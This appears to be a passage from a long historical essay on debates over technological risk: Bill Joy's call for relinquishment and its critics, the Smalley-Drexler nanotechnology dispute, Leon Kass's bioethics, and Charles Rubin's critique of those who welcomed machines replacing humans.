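Joy's opponents on relinquishment were mainly Merkle and Moravec. Merkle argued that research should continue because people who stopped would not understand the dangers they were talking about, "bad guys" would get the technology anyway, and it could save lives. The first reason is a difficulty for Joy, because he wanted to stop before the knowledge existed, when people know least about the risk. But sometimes the only way to find out whether something dangerous is possible is to make it. In 2011, for example, two laboratories produced strains of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which showed that such spread was possible.

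Merkle also had a technical answer to grey goo, which he called the *broadcast architecture*. A bacterium carries its own instructions in its DNA, so it can copy itself wherever it finds food. Merkle's nanomachines would not carry a full set of instructions and would receive each step from a central computer, so switching off the transmitter would stop the copying. That would be a sensible precaution against accidents, but an attacker could build machines that carried their own instructions. According to Ceptual Institute, Joy asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive and did not get a direct answer.

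In a talk transcribed at organism.earth, Moravec used Joy's own premise to argue against him. If these technologies needed no special materials or large factories, he said, the chance of stopping them was "essentially zero". He compared them to dynamite. Knowledge of how to make explosives in a sense copies itself, since it passes from person to person through books. There have been attacks, but societies have developed ways of dealing with them. If someone released an engineered disease, he expected a thousand times as many people to work on a defence as had created it.

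The Covid-19 pandemic was a fair test of this argument, wherever the virus came from. Researchers designed a vaccine within days of getting the virus's genome in January 2020, as quickly as Moravec could have hoped. Testing and manufacturing it took until December, and by then governments had reported more than 1.5 million deaths. A much deadlier virus that spread as fast would have killed a large part of humanity before vaccine trials were finished. Dynamite gives people more time to respond because it doesn't spread from one victim to the next.

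Holland suggested setting up bodies to regulate and discuss the dangers, as people had done after the Manhattan Project. He thought the priority was to avoid irreversible mistakes. Kurzweil read out a fake press release in which Joy announced that he was giving up all work on hardware and software, and the audience laughed. Kurzweil later conceded that pursuing everything at full speed was probably naive and that some caution was wise. The Foresight Institute, with which the panelist Merkle was affiliated, called the event the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years.

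### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter had always thought that a machine could have a mind, but he expected it to take hundreds of years. By 2000 he was already less confident that it would take so long. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence, but Deep Blue beat the world champion without it. David Cope's composing program upset him more. When Hofstadter lectured at a music school, a pianist played two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by the program, and many of the teachers there mistook the program's mazurka for Chopin's.

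In 2014 Douglas Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers that he was terrified, but in public he continued to write dismissively about language models. He openly changed his position in a June 2023 podcast interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023). He said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines would soon eclipse the human race. Asked what "soon" meant, he said part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

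He was puzzled that signals pass through a language model in only one direction, because he had built his theory of the self on loops. The puzzle is smaller than he thought, because the model uses each word it produces as input when choosing the next, which is a kind of loop.

Hofstadter's reversal is good evidence of how far AI exceeded a well-informed sceptic's expectations. It is much weaker evidence of when machines will surpass people at everything, and he claimed no special knowledge of that.

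### Brown and Duguid's reply

Twelve days after the symposium, the magazine *The Industry Standard* ran the best-known reply to Joy. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) argued that Joy had tunnel vision, because he looked at technology and left out everything around it. John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and ran its research centre in Palo Alto, where Merkle and Drexler had both worked. Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley.

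John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid compared Joy's fears with the hopes people had for nuclear power in the 1950s. Futurists then expected reactors to become so small and cheap that every house would have one. Their reasoning seemed sound, but it left out the environmental movement, protesters, regulators, arms treaties, and the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which together greatly slowed the growth of nuclear power.

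In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of their reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid (2001) added examples of failed predictions about nuclear power. In 1940 a Caltech physicist, R. M. Langer, promised cars that would run on a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter, though he thought most families would prefer to travel by nuclear rocket. As late as 1974, experts were forecasting that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, when it actually had about 100.

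Brown and Duguid's more recent example was genetically modified food. The industry had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s until European regulators, Indian protesters and nervous consumers obstructed it. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and then had to spend hundreds of millions dealing with contaminated crops. Brown and Duguid concluded that technology and society shape each other, so nobody can forecast one without the other.

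That is true, and Joy had said little about it. But their examples are all products that somebody has to sell. Voters can block a power station they can see, and shoppers can refuse to buy a food, but neither can do much about a secret laboratory. Protest held back nuclear power far more than nuclear weapons, and Joy was worried about the deadly uses of technology. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Modified crops also recovered, and now cover more than 90 per cent of the American land planted with maize and soybeans, although an expert whom the pair quoted in 2001 had declared food biotechnology dead.

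Brown and Duguid also complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". Once somebody has taken the first step, they treat all the later ones as trivial. Joy had gone from a protein that helps to copy itself to a whole species of robots, and from computer simulations of nanomachines to nanomachines out of control. The mistake is easy to put in numbers. If a disaster needs five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the one before it has, the chance of all five is

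0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent,

though every single step looks likely.

Their historical case was Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued around 1800 that population doubles at regular intervals while food supply grows only by equal amounts. Over eight intervals of 25 years, he expected

population: 2⁸ = 256 times as large

food: 1 + 8 = 9 times as large.

Population grew about sixfold in the two centuries after Malthus's prediction, and food production kept up. Malthus had not foreseen better farming or smaller families. Brown and Duguid thought his error had done harm by giving governments a reason to treat the poor harshly. They feared that people who exaggerated the dangers of new technologies might likewise persuade societies to give up civil liberties.

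This is a useful warning to anyone who extrapolates, but it doesn't show how big the remaining steps are. The pair made a bad mistake of their own in thinking the steps to intelligent machines were enormous. They wrote that robots suffered from an "inability to learn in any significant way", and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old.

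Brown and Duguid's claim about robot learning was too strong even for 2000. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM had built a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. A neural network at Carnegie Mellon had learned to steer a van by watching a person drive, and by the late 1990s banks were using networks that had learned to read handwritten cheques. Brown and Duguid would have been right to say that nobody had got a robot to learn many different things. Instead they treated the limits of existing machines as lasting, which is also a kind of tunnel vision. Engineers later made AI work through learning, and the language skills of a five-year-old were among the first abilities it produced.

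They also joked that artificial life would be no threat until it could enter a debate, sing in a choir or survive a committee meeting, but in 2019 an IBM program debated a champion human debater before an audience. They cited a robotics conference at MIT in 2000, where specialists rated the possibility that robots would "eventually" displace human beings on a scale from zero to five and collectively answered zero. This evidence was no stronger, because nobody knew enough to rule out displacement for all time.

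They were more convincing on self-copying. They pointed out that no organism copies itself without help from its surroundings. A tropical seaweed that escaped from aquariums spread over the Mediterranean sea floor because it found a good niche with no predators. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently runs out of them, and human hosts can also organise against it. They argued that an artificial replicator would start weak and depend on special conditions, so people could control it by controlling those conditions.

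Australia's attempt to control rabbits fits this quite well. The government released the myxoma virus in 1950. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, but milder strains soon took over and the rabbits survived. An engineered germ might well fail to exterminate a species too, but it could still kill many people in the first year. Brown and Duguid accepted that people might do terrible damage short of extinction.

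Joy wanted individual scientists to refuse dangerous work, but these critics doubted that this would achieve much. They wanted new institutions, like those Americans had invented in the early twentieth century in response to factories and crowded cities, but did not say what these should be. They also thought that a warning like Joy's could prove false because people acted on it, so Joy's critics could not safely tell everyone to relax.

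### Giving up less

Kurzweil supported a limited form of relinquishment, which he later called *fine-grained relinquishment*, in which researchers give up particular dangerous technologies but keep the field as a whole. His main example came from the Foresight Institute's guidelines, which asked nanotechnologists not to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. He thought Joy's broader version would only drive the work underground, where the least scrupulous people would do it.

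Kurzweil relied on the comparison with an immune system. In *The Singularity Is Near* he pointed out that people had already lived for decades with one artificial self-replicator, the computer virus. People developed defences against each new one, and the damage stayed small compared with the benefits of computers. At Stanford he had suggested that communication over the internet could act as an immune system for society.

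The obvious objection is that computer viruses don't kill people. Kurzweil answered that this also makes people more willing to release them and leads society to put less effort into stopping them. Still, a company can wipe an infected computer and restore its files, which a doctor can't do with a patient. The immune system Kurzweil described also improves in response to attacks, so it is a good defence against a long series of moderate threats but not against a single disaster that leaves no survivors.

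In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil wrote an article for *The New York Times* called "Recipe for Destruction". Scientists had just published the full genome of the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Joy and Kurzweil called this extremely foolish, and asked for international agreements to limit such publications and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. They now largely agreed about biology, since Kurzweil had accepted that some knowledge should stay secret and Joy was asking for the kind of defence he had dismissed five years before.

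Michael Dertouzos, who headed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, argued in "Not by Reason Alone", a 2000 column for *Technology Review*, that nobody had grounds for saying either that machines would become intelligent or that they wouldn't. Faster chips, he wrote, were not evidence either way. He also thought it arrogant to suppose that people could work out a technology's distant effects by logic and then act on their conclusions. But this objection applies equally to predictions that things will probably turn out well, and people who can't see far ahead may have more reason to go slowly.

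George Gilder, a conservative writer on technology, and Richard Vigilante attacked Joy's politics. In "Stop Everything . . . It's Techno-Horror!", which *The American Spectator* published in March 2001, they treated relinquishment as a new excuse for government control, now that socialism had lost its appeal. They had found a real problem, because a state able to carry out the inspections Joy had in mind could use the same powers for other purposes. But the risk that a government might abuse those powers doesn't make germs any less dangerous.

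The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Joy had quoted on the atomic bomb, replied in "The Future Needs Us!", published in *The New York Review of Books* in February 2003. The essay reviewed *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about a swarm of tiny robots that hunts people. Dyson pointed out that air resistance matters more as a flying object gets smaller. A robot of that size could fly at only about a tenth of an inch per second, too slow to catch a person.

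Dyson took engineered diseases much more seriously, but he thought Joy gave biologists too little credit for policing themselves. In 1974 leading researchers called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they met at Asilomar in California, agreed on safety rules and resumed the research. The biologist Matthew Meselson had earlier helped to persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, and Joy modelled relinquishment on that decision. Dyson also quoted John Milton, who in 1644 asked Parliament not to require printers to get a licence for each book. Milton knew that some books did harm, but he thought censorship would do more harm.

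Asilomar is probably the best precedent anyone offered in this debate. It shows that scientists can voluntarily stop research on a narrow subject, at least for a while. But few people could do the experiments then, most of them knew one another, and they needed well-equipped laboratories and public grants. Joy did not expect these advantages to last. The comparison with books is weaker, because the technologies he feared could directly kill people who had never heard of them, in a way that books cannot.

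### Could anyone build an assembler?

Joy's fear of grey goo depended on the chemical claim that Drexler's molecular builders, or *assemblers*, could make more assemblers. If such machines are impossible, then so is the kind of goo Joy described.

Smalley, who taught at Rice University in Texas, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped molecule of carbon. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he first showed why Drexler's plan needed machines that copy themselves. Suppose one assembler places a billion atoms per second. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so it would need

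6 × 10²³ ÷ 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds,

or 19 million years. But if the assembler itself consists of a billion atoms, it can copy itself in one second. After a minute of doubling there would be 2⁶⁰ of them, weighing more than 20 kilograms. The same arithmetic makes assemblers both useful and frightening.

Smalley then gave two reasons why they could not work. A chemical reaction involves all the atoms around the spot where it happens, perhaps a dozen, so the machine would need many fingers to control them. The fingers are also made of atoms, so there isn't room for them in a space about a billionth of a metre across. He called this the *fat fingers* problem. The second was the *sticky fingers* problem, that an atom may bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

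Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by joining small molecules in the order its instructions specify. It holds two molecules in the right position to react, without gripping each atom separately.

Drexler and Smalley debated whether Drexler's molecular machines could work in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, two days before President Bush signed a law to fund nanotechnology research. Smalley agreed that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but said that they need water to do it, so a machine that worked like them could make the materials of living things but not steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his machines would use mechanical arms and conveyors, without any liquid, to bring reactive molecules together. Smalley answered that Drexler was repeating an old mistake, because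 pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react as one wants, any more than pushing two people together makes them fall in love. He ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children".

Neither Drexler nor Smalley proved his case. Experiments had already shown that the sticky-finger problem could sometimes be overcome. In 1999 two researchers at Cornell used the tip of a microscope to pick up a single molecule of carbon monoxide and bond it to an iron atom. In 2003 a Japanese team pulled one silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place. But these were single operations in specially prepared conditions, and an assembler would have to perform billions of them in a row almost without error. Drexler had calculations to support that possibility, but no working machine. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could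 yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do.

By 2004, Drexler had moved away from the self-copying assembler. That year he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Nanotechnology* that a molecular factory could consist of parts fixed in place, like the machines in an ordinary factory, with nothing in it that could survive outside. They said runaway replicators would then be very unlikely to appear by accident, and someone would have to design them on purpose. This weakened Joy's fear of an accident, but it didn't address his concern that someone might use replicators in an attack.

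Even if Smalley was entirely right, Joy still had much to worry about. Smalley's argument was about dry machines made of hard materials. It doesn't apply to bacteria and viruses, which copy themselves well in water and which people were already learning to redesign.

### Joy after 2000

Joy said in 2001 that the technology industry had responded little to his warning. He worked on a book about it but never published it. He left Sun in September 2003 and became a partner at Kleiner Perkins, a prominent Silicon Valley investment firm, in January 2005. A year later the firm started a $200 million fund for companies working on defences against pandemics and biological attack.

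Joy's firm was now paying people to develop the kind of shields he had rejected in 2000, which was a long way from relinquishment. At the TED conference in 2006, he also suggested that companies doing dangerous work should have to insure themselves against catastrophe, so that the riskiest research would become the most expensive. This might well restrain a company that handled deadly viruses, but a lone attacker wouldn't buy a policy, and no insurer could pay for the worst case.

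In 2026 the leading AI companies began to hold back some of their work, though on a much smaller scale than Joy had wanted. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in his November essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first, which is close to what Merkle had told Joy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pauses in training, a model held back for more safety work, and a review before any model moves to the next stage. Joy wanted people not to pursue certain knowledge, whereas both companies still intend to pursue it, but more slowly. They also face the verification problem Joy raised. In June,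 as Olson and Schechner reported, Anthropic said that a general pause would need a way to check that everyone had stopped, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic's own delay is no easier to check because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original starting date.

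## Why did Leon Kass oppose remaking human beings?

Leon Kass thought that much of what is best in human life depends on its limits, especially the need for effort and the certainty of death. He believed that people who used biotechnology to escape those limits would lose more than they gained. He welcomed medicine that heals the sick, but he opposed cloning people and distrusted drugs, genes and implants meant to make healthy people better than human. He wrote almost nothing about intelligent machines, but Charles Rubin, a political scientist who wrote for the same magazine as Kass, discussed Moravec and Kurzweil directly.

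Kass trained as a doctor and then as a biochemist. In 1967, when Kass was a young researcher at the National Institutes of Health, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested in *The Washington Post* that cloning could preserve superior human genes. Kass wrote to the paper that programming human reproduction would dehumanise people. He later taught at the University of Chicago. His essays rely more on Homer, Plato and the Bible than on professional bioethics, which he said turned the big human questions into "pretty thin gruel".

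### A council that could only advise

In August 2001, in a televised speech about stem cells, President Bush announced that Kass would lead a new council on bioethics. Bush created it by executive order in November. *Creation of the President's Council on Bioethics* (2001), printed in the Federal Register, let the council hold hearings and write reports, but not approve research or draft regulations. The president appointed up to 18 members to two-year terms and chose the chairman. The council would close after two years unless he extended it. According to SourceWatch's *President's Council on Bioethics*, Bush let Kass choose the other members.

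The members of the President's Council on Bioethics included Fukuyama, the philosopher Michael Sandel, the columnist Charles Krauthammer and the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn, who later won a Nobel Prize. The council held 22 ninety-minute public sessions on enhancement before it published *Beyond Therapy* (2003). Kass wrote in the preface that not every member shared every concern in the report.

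In February 2004 the White House dropped Blackburn, who supported embryo research, and the ethicist William May from the council, and appointed three new members. That spring Blackburn and the geneticist Janet Rowley, who was still a member, complained in *PLoS Biology* that the council's reports might have distorted the potential of biomedical research and the motives of some researchers. Kass gave up the chair in 2005. The council closed in June 2009, after President Obama decided to replace it with a body that would give more practical advice, according to The New Atlantis' *The President's Council on Bioethics*.

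### The wisdom of repugnance

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Kass attacked the idea of cloning people in *The New Republic* that June. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a longer version of the article, Kass (1998) observed that most people found human cloning revolting but could not say why. He conceded that revulsion "is not an argument", and that people now calmly accept some things that used to disgust them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance expresses wisdom that nobody can fully put into words. His main example was incest between a father and his consenting daughter. He thought someone who objected only to the genetic risk for their children would miss most of what is wrong with it.

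Kass argued that nearly everyone recoils from human cloning, and that in crucial cases such a reaction is a sign that something is seriously wrong. He considered cloning one of those cases because it interferes with the way human beings come into the world. He concluded that anyone who wants to allow cloning must show that the revulsion is only timidity or superstition.

There is some evidence that people hold moral views they can't defend. In about 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told students a story about an adult brother and sister who slept together once, in secret, with two kinds of contraception, and were glad they had. Most of the students condemned it, and many still did after an interviewer had answered all their reasons. This fits what Kass said about incest, but it doesn't show that the students were right.

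The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave the most damaging reply in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She argued that disgust is mostly a fear of contamination and of reminders that we are animals, and that people have directed it at Jews, women, gay men and low-caste Indians. People can condemn rape or murder without disgust by pointing to the victim, and disgust is least reliable when there is no victim. In 1958 only 4 per cent of Americans told the polling firm Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people. Many of the others would have described their feelings about such marriages in the words Kass used about cloning.

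A defender can still treat repugnance as weak evidence. If people recoil from 90 per cent of wrong practices and 30 per cent of harmless new ones, revulsion triples the odds that a practice is wrong, so someone who had thought the chances even should now put them at 75 per cent. If people recoil from 80 per cent of harmless new practices, the figure rises only to 53 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often harmless practices disgust people, which Kass did not try to estimate.

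He also gave ordinary reasons. The Scottish team had used 277 adult cell nuclei to get one living lamb, so the first attempts to clone a person would be reckless experiments on a child. He argued that a clone would grow up being compared with someone who had already lived with the same genes, and that parents who chose those genes would be treating a child as a product. The safety argument is very strong, but it would no longer hold if the technique improved. The other two apply only to the extent that parents expect the child to repeat the original's life, and parents sometimes make the same mistake without any technology.

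In the early 1970s Kass also opposed in vitro fertilisation (IVF), partly because he thought it would weaken the support that biological parenthood gives to marriage. More than ten million people have since been born through IVF, and few people find them disturbing. BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* calls Kass's phrase "the wisdom of repugnance" perhaps his most enduring legacy to other bioethicists, many of whom ridicule it.

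### Is it good that people die?

In May 2000 Kass gave a lecture in Jerusalem on whether medicine should try to defeat death. The published version, First Things' *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, takes its title from the Jewish toast "to life". He had recently heard a professor from a leading rabbinical seminary say that Judaism would welcome the biomedical pursuit of immortality, and he wanted to explain why it shouldn't. His argument runs roughly as follows:

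1. People take life seriously, notice beauty and make sacrifices for others partly because they know their time is short.
2. Much longer lives would weaken that knowledge.
3. What people want most deeply, such as wisdom, complete love or the presence of God, is not something that extra years can supply.
4. People who try to stay young for ever have little room for the children who would replace them.
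5. A much longer life would therefore be worse, even for the person who lived it.

Kass asked whether a professional tennis player would enjoy playing 25 per cent more games, or whether Don Juan would be happier with 1,250 seductions than with 1,000. He wrote that Homer's gods are immortal but shallow, while Odysseus turns down immortality with a goddess to go home to his ageing wife. He conceded that friendship and the desire to understand the world might keep growing even if life had no limit. He said that there is nothing good about the death of a child, and that he was arguing against his own strong wish to live.

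The first premise is plausible, since people often do more when a deadline is near. But it supports having some limit, not the present one. Someone who expected to live to 150 would still have limited time, and could still die for a friend. Kass answered that nobody who wants more years can say how many would be enough, since someone who welcomes ten has no obvious reason to refuse twenty. He concluded that the wish for a longer life is really a wish never to die. That doesn't follow, because a person can want a longer holiday without being able to name the ideal length or wanting it to last for ever.

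The 20th century is a rough test of Kass's argument. An American aged 20 could expect to live to about 63 in 1900 and to about 78 in 2000. That gain of 15 years is close to the 20 in one of Kass's examples, yet it would be hard to show that people in 2000 loved less deeply or worked less seriously. They did have fewer children, as he would have predicted. The President's Council on Bioethics noted this too, but conceded that higher incomes and better contraception were also causes.

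Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed another test in 2006, which was to ask people who think longer lives would be bad whether shorter ones would be good. Anyone who says no has to explain why the present length happens to be about right. Kass had a partial explanation. In "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls" (Kass 2003), he described a natural life as about three generations long, with a time for growing up, a time for ruling and having children, and a time for understanding it all and cheering on one's descendants. He had suggested in Jerusalem that evolution might have fitted the human lifespan to this task. But evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, which need not be the best life for anyone.

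Kass was more persuasive about what would happen if everybody lived longer. One vigorous man of 120 does no harm, but a whole generation of them might keep the best jobs for a century, and sons might never surpass their fathers. An individual can't avoid this by refusing the treatment. This is a good reason to worry about how a society would share power, though new rules about retirement or terms of office would be a milder remedy than keeping lifespans as they are. *Living Forever as Leon Kass*, a post on the blog Bioethics Today, criticized Kass for never explaining why a technology that lets people be human for longer should threaten their humanity.

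### Gifts, effort and a drug for bad memories

Kass would have been uneasy about an enhancement drug even if it were safe, free and voluntary. He thought the usual objections, that a drug might be unsafe, give some people an unfair advantage or put pressure on others to take it, overlooked the main problem. He compared people who complain only about unequal access to diners who say the food is contaminated and the portions are too small.

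Sandel had suggested to the council that enhancement shows a failure to appreciate life as a gift. Kass liked this as a warning against arrogance, but pointed out that nature's gifts include smallpox and cancer, so gratitude isn't enough to decide which gifts to keep. He therefore added that each species has its own given nature, and that something in human nature is good and deserves protection. He argued that turning a man into a cockroach would degrade him, and that turning him into more than a man might do so too.

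In his argument about effort, Kass compared a person who slowly becomes brave by facing frightening situations with one who takes a pill that removes fear. The first can see how the practice led to the result, while the pill works on the body without the person doing or understanding anything. Following Aristotle, Kass held that human flourishing consists in activity. He concluded that someone who gets the result from a pill has missed the activity that made it worth having. As an example, he imagined a woman who says she loves him only because she has taken "erotogenin", a drug that perfectly imitates falling in love.

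The council applied similar reasoning to a real drug, propranolol, which doctors prescribe for heart disease. It blocks the stress hormones that make emotional memories unusually strong. Larry Cahill and his colleagues had shown volunteers slides with either a dull story or a tragic one. Two weeks later, people who had heard the tragic story without taking the drug remembered more than those who had heard the dull one. People who had taken propranolol beforehand found the tragic story just as sad, but remembered it no better than the dull one. In 2002 Roger Pitman's team reported giving the drug to emergency-room patients within six hours of a traumatic event, usually a car accident. A month later, these patients had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress than patients given a placebo. By three months the symptoms were about equal, though reminders of the event still produced weaker bodily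 reactions in those who had taken the drug.

The council imagined a man who sees a murder and takes a stronger version of this drug. He remembers the facts but feels nothing, and he may come to say that the murder "wasn't so terrible". The council argued that people judge events partly by how they feel when they remember them, so a drug that removes the feeling will falsify the judgment. The council also saw a practical problem. The drug works only if people take it soon after the event, before anyone knows who will go on to suffer, so doctors would give it to many people who would have recovered anyway.

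The practical problem is serious, but the moral argument is weaker, because people can know that something was terrible without feeling it again. A judge who never saw a murder can still sentence the murderer. Remembering an event with terror also doesn't necessarily make the memory more accurate. A woman who panics at every passing car because of one accident has a false idea of how dangerous cars are, and a drug that calmed her might correct it. The council agreed that some memories are so crushing that the wish to blunt them is understandable. Later trials mostly failed to show that propranolol prevents post-traumatic stress, so doctors still have no reliable drug of the kind the council feared.

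Kass allowed exceptions that narrow his argument about effort. He did not consider it cheating to use drugs to steady a surgeon's hand or keep a pianist's palms dry, and he admitted that someone who studies after drinking coffee is still the one doing the learning. These drugs help people act, whereas erotogenin replaces the thing it imitates. The distinction is useful, but it makes many enhancements acceptable, including better memory, since a student who had it would still have to read the books.

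### Does "dignity" mean anything?

Kass often put his case in terms of human dignity, and critics objected to the word. In December 2003 the philosopher Ruth Macklin published an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* called "Dignity is a useless concept". She had defended cloning before an earlier national commission, and Kass had quoted her testimony with disapproval. Macklin argued that in medical ethics dignity means only respect for persons, especially their right to decide for themselves. She said that writers who use it to mean something else rarely explain what would violate it, and gave the council's report on cloning as an example. On her view, anyone who tells the murder witness that the drug offends his dignity must still give him a reason, because the word doesn't supply one.

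Bostrom kept the word "dignity" but separated two meanings of it in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). One is the basic moral status that every person has, and the other is a kind of excellence that people have in different degrees. He saw no reason why posthumans should lack either. In his view, a person's worth depends on what the person is and can become, not on whether the cause was a parent, a school or a drug. He answered Kass's appeal to our given nature by pointing out that this nature includes a tendency towards murder, racism and torture, so a trait isn't worth protecting just because it is natural to humans. Kass had made a similar point about smallpox. Kass therefore needed a way to pick out the good parts of human nature, and he could use the same test to judge an enhancement directly, without asking whether it was natural.

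The council returned to the subject in 2008 with *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, a 555-page collection to which both Kass and Bostrom contributed. The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked it in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, an article in The New Republic. He thought the council was using a vague word to obstruct new treatments that could make millions of people better off. Pinker argued that ideas of dignity vary between cultures, that people readily give it up for something better, as when they undergo a colonoscopy, and that tyrants love it. His examples concern composure and appearances. A patient having a colonoscopy loses some composure but keeps the moral status that entitles him to careful treatment, so the example doesn't settle much about what Kass meant by dignity.

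Kass's defenders had two main answers. One was that respect for choice covers too few people. A newborn baby and a man with severe dementia can't make decisions, yet nobody may treat them as objects. CBC Network's *Kass in the Firing Line* (2003) accused mainstream bioethics of measuring worth by mental capacity, and quoted a leading bioethicist who would give the highest moral status to any sufficiently rational being, including machines. Macklin could reply that babies have interests even before they can choose, but then respect for autonomy is not enough on its own. The other answer was that Kass wanted to forbid little. Diana Schaub, a political scientist Bush appointed to the council in 2004, pointed out in *Methuselah and Us* that *Beyond Therapy* contains no policy proposals and accepts each person's right to pursue happiness. Her defence works for that report but not for cloning,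 which Kass did want Congress to ban. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, his testimony for such a bill, Kass said it would give people some control over technologies that threatened to bring about a "post-human" future.

### How much did Kass say about machines?

Kass used "post-human" to mean people altered by biology. Neither his lecture on mortality nor his 2003 essay "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls" mentions the singularity, uploading or machines cleverer than people. The lecture mentions brain implants once, in a list of new techniques, and the essay discusses them in a few sentences. There Kass called the joining of brains and machines a "bizarre prospect", noted that it had begun with efforts to help blind and deaf people, and placed downloading the *Oxford English Dictionary* into one's head among the "wilder imaginings".

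Kass asked whether he would know physics if an implanted chip put a physics textbook into his brain. He thought not, just as owning a calculator doesn't teach anyone arithmetic. That is right if the chip only supplies sentences on request. But if he could then solve new problems and explain his reasoning, it would be hard to say what knowledge he lacked, even though he had done no work to get it.

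*Beyond Therapy* repeats this passage almost word for word, and also discusses chess. The council said that a computer plays without nerves, hopes or ambition, and called its play "really a kind of simulation". It said people go on playing because only they can play as human beings. Searle had said much the same about Deep Blue. The council was right that people would keep playing. But it also asked, in a footnote, whether anyone would want to watch two computers play each other, and since 2010 thousands of people have watched such matches online.

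Kass probably neglected machines because of his broader interests rather than for technical reasons. When an interviewer asked him about biotechnology in First Things' *An Interview with Leon Kass* (2006), he said that his real subject was a wider "technological mentality", the belief that people can master every part of life, including marriage and grief, through the right technique. A mood pill illustrated that belief as well as a robot did, and was much closer to ordinary life. Some of his arguments also apply to uploading. He thought that anyone who chose immortality would gain a great benefit only by becoming someone else. Vinge had raised the same doubt about minds that kept growing for thousands of years. But Kass had no argument about what would happen if people stayed as they were and built something cleverer than themselves.

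### Charles Rubin against the "extinctionists"

*The New Atlantis* published Kass's "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls" in its first issue, in spring 2003. The same issue carried an essay that did deal with intelligent machines, Charles Rubin's "Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature". Rubin, who taught at Duquesne University, called Moravec, Kurzweil and two like-minded authors "extinctionists" because they expected machines to replace biological humans and approved of it. He described a future shaped by an intelligence beyond human comprehension, though he did not use the word "singularity".

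Rubin refused to rely on the claim that such machines were impossible, writing that critics who did so were betting that they knew the limits of human ingenuity. He asked instead whether anyone had a reason to want this future. His main argument challenged the word "we" in Kurzweil's claim that we will become software. Moravec held that a person is a pattern, so a copy of the pattern in a robot would be the same person. Rubin answered that a mind with perfect memory, new senses and enormously faster thought would have little in common with the person it came from. The closest comparison he could find was between an adult and the baby that adult once was. Moravec admitted that uploaded people would have to replace themselves bit by bit to stay competitive, until their old memories ended up in "a dusty archive".

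Rubin argued that if the robots would not be us, promises of immortality or perfect health give us no reason to want their world. We also could not count on the robots to be kind, because love and curiosity belong to creatures with our bodies and history, and machines that redesign themselves might not choose to keep them. If the robots did inherit human traits, they would also inherit conflict. Kurzweil expected about half of their computing power to go to security.

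This argument is better than most critics' because it accepts the forecasts and reasons from them. Its weak point is the comparison with babies. Adults can't remember infancy and have almost nothing in common with their infant selves, yet hardly anyone thinks that growing up is a kind of death or that a baby would be better off staying a baby. People can also care about a future they won't see. Kass praised parents for making way for children who would replace them, and Moravec called his robots "mind children" for that reason. To reject the comparison between robots and children, Rubin needed his other claim, that these children might share nothing their parents loved. Bostrom had argued in 1998 that a machine would keep the values its makers gave it. If so, the outcome would depend on whether the makers chose well and made no mistakes, which neither Rubin nor Bostrom could know.

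Rubin also rejected the idea that evolution obliges people to step aside, arguing that a species that can guide its own evolution has no duty to use that power to abolish itself. He mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose people destroy most of their machines to save their humanity. He did not propose anything similar, and he thought even limiting the power of computers was unpromising, because they were too useful and there was no natural place to stop. He wanted people to understand and defend what is distinctive in human life, so that it would be harder to persuade them that a machine was their equal. Joy had asked for far more three years earlier. Rubin's remedy might keep people from choosing to become machines, but it would not stop a company from building machines that made the choice irrelevant.

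In 2003, Rubin considered the danger of conscious machines driving people to extinction remote. In *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility*, Rubin (2011) still called truly sentient artificial intelligence "a dream", though by then he was asking what moral rules independent machines would need. After seeing the progress of neural networks, Rubin (2018) concluded that trying to build a human-like mind might not be "a fool's errand" after all.

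## Why did Francis Fukuyama call transhumanism dangerous, and who agreed?

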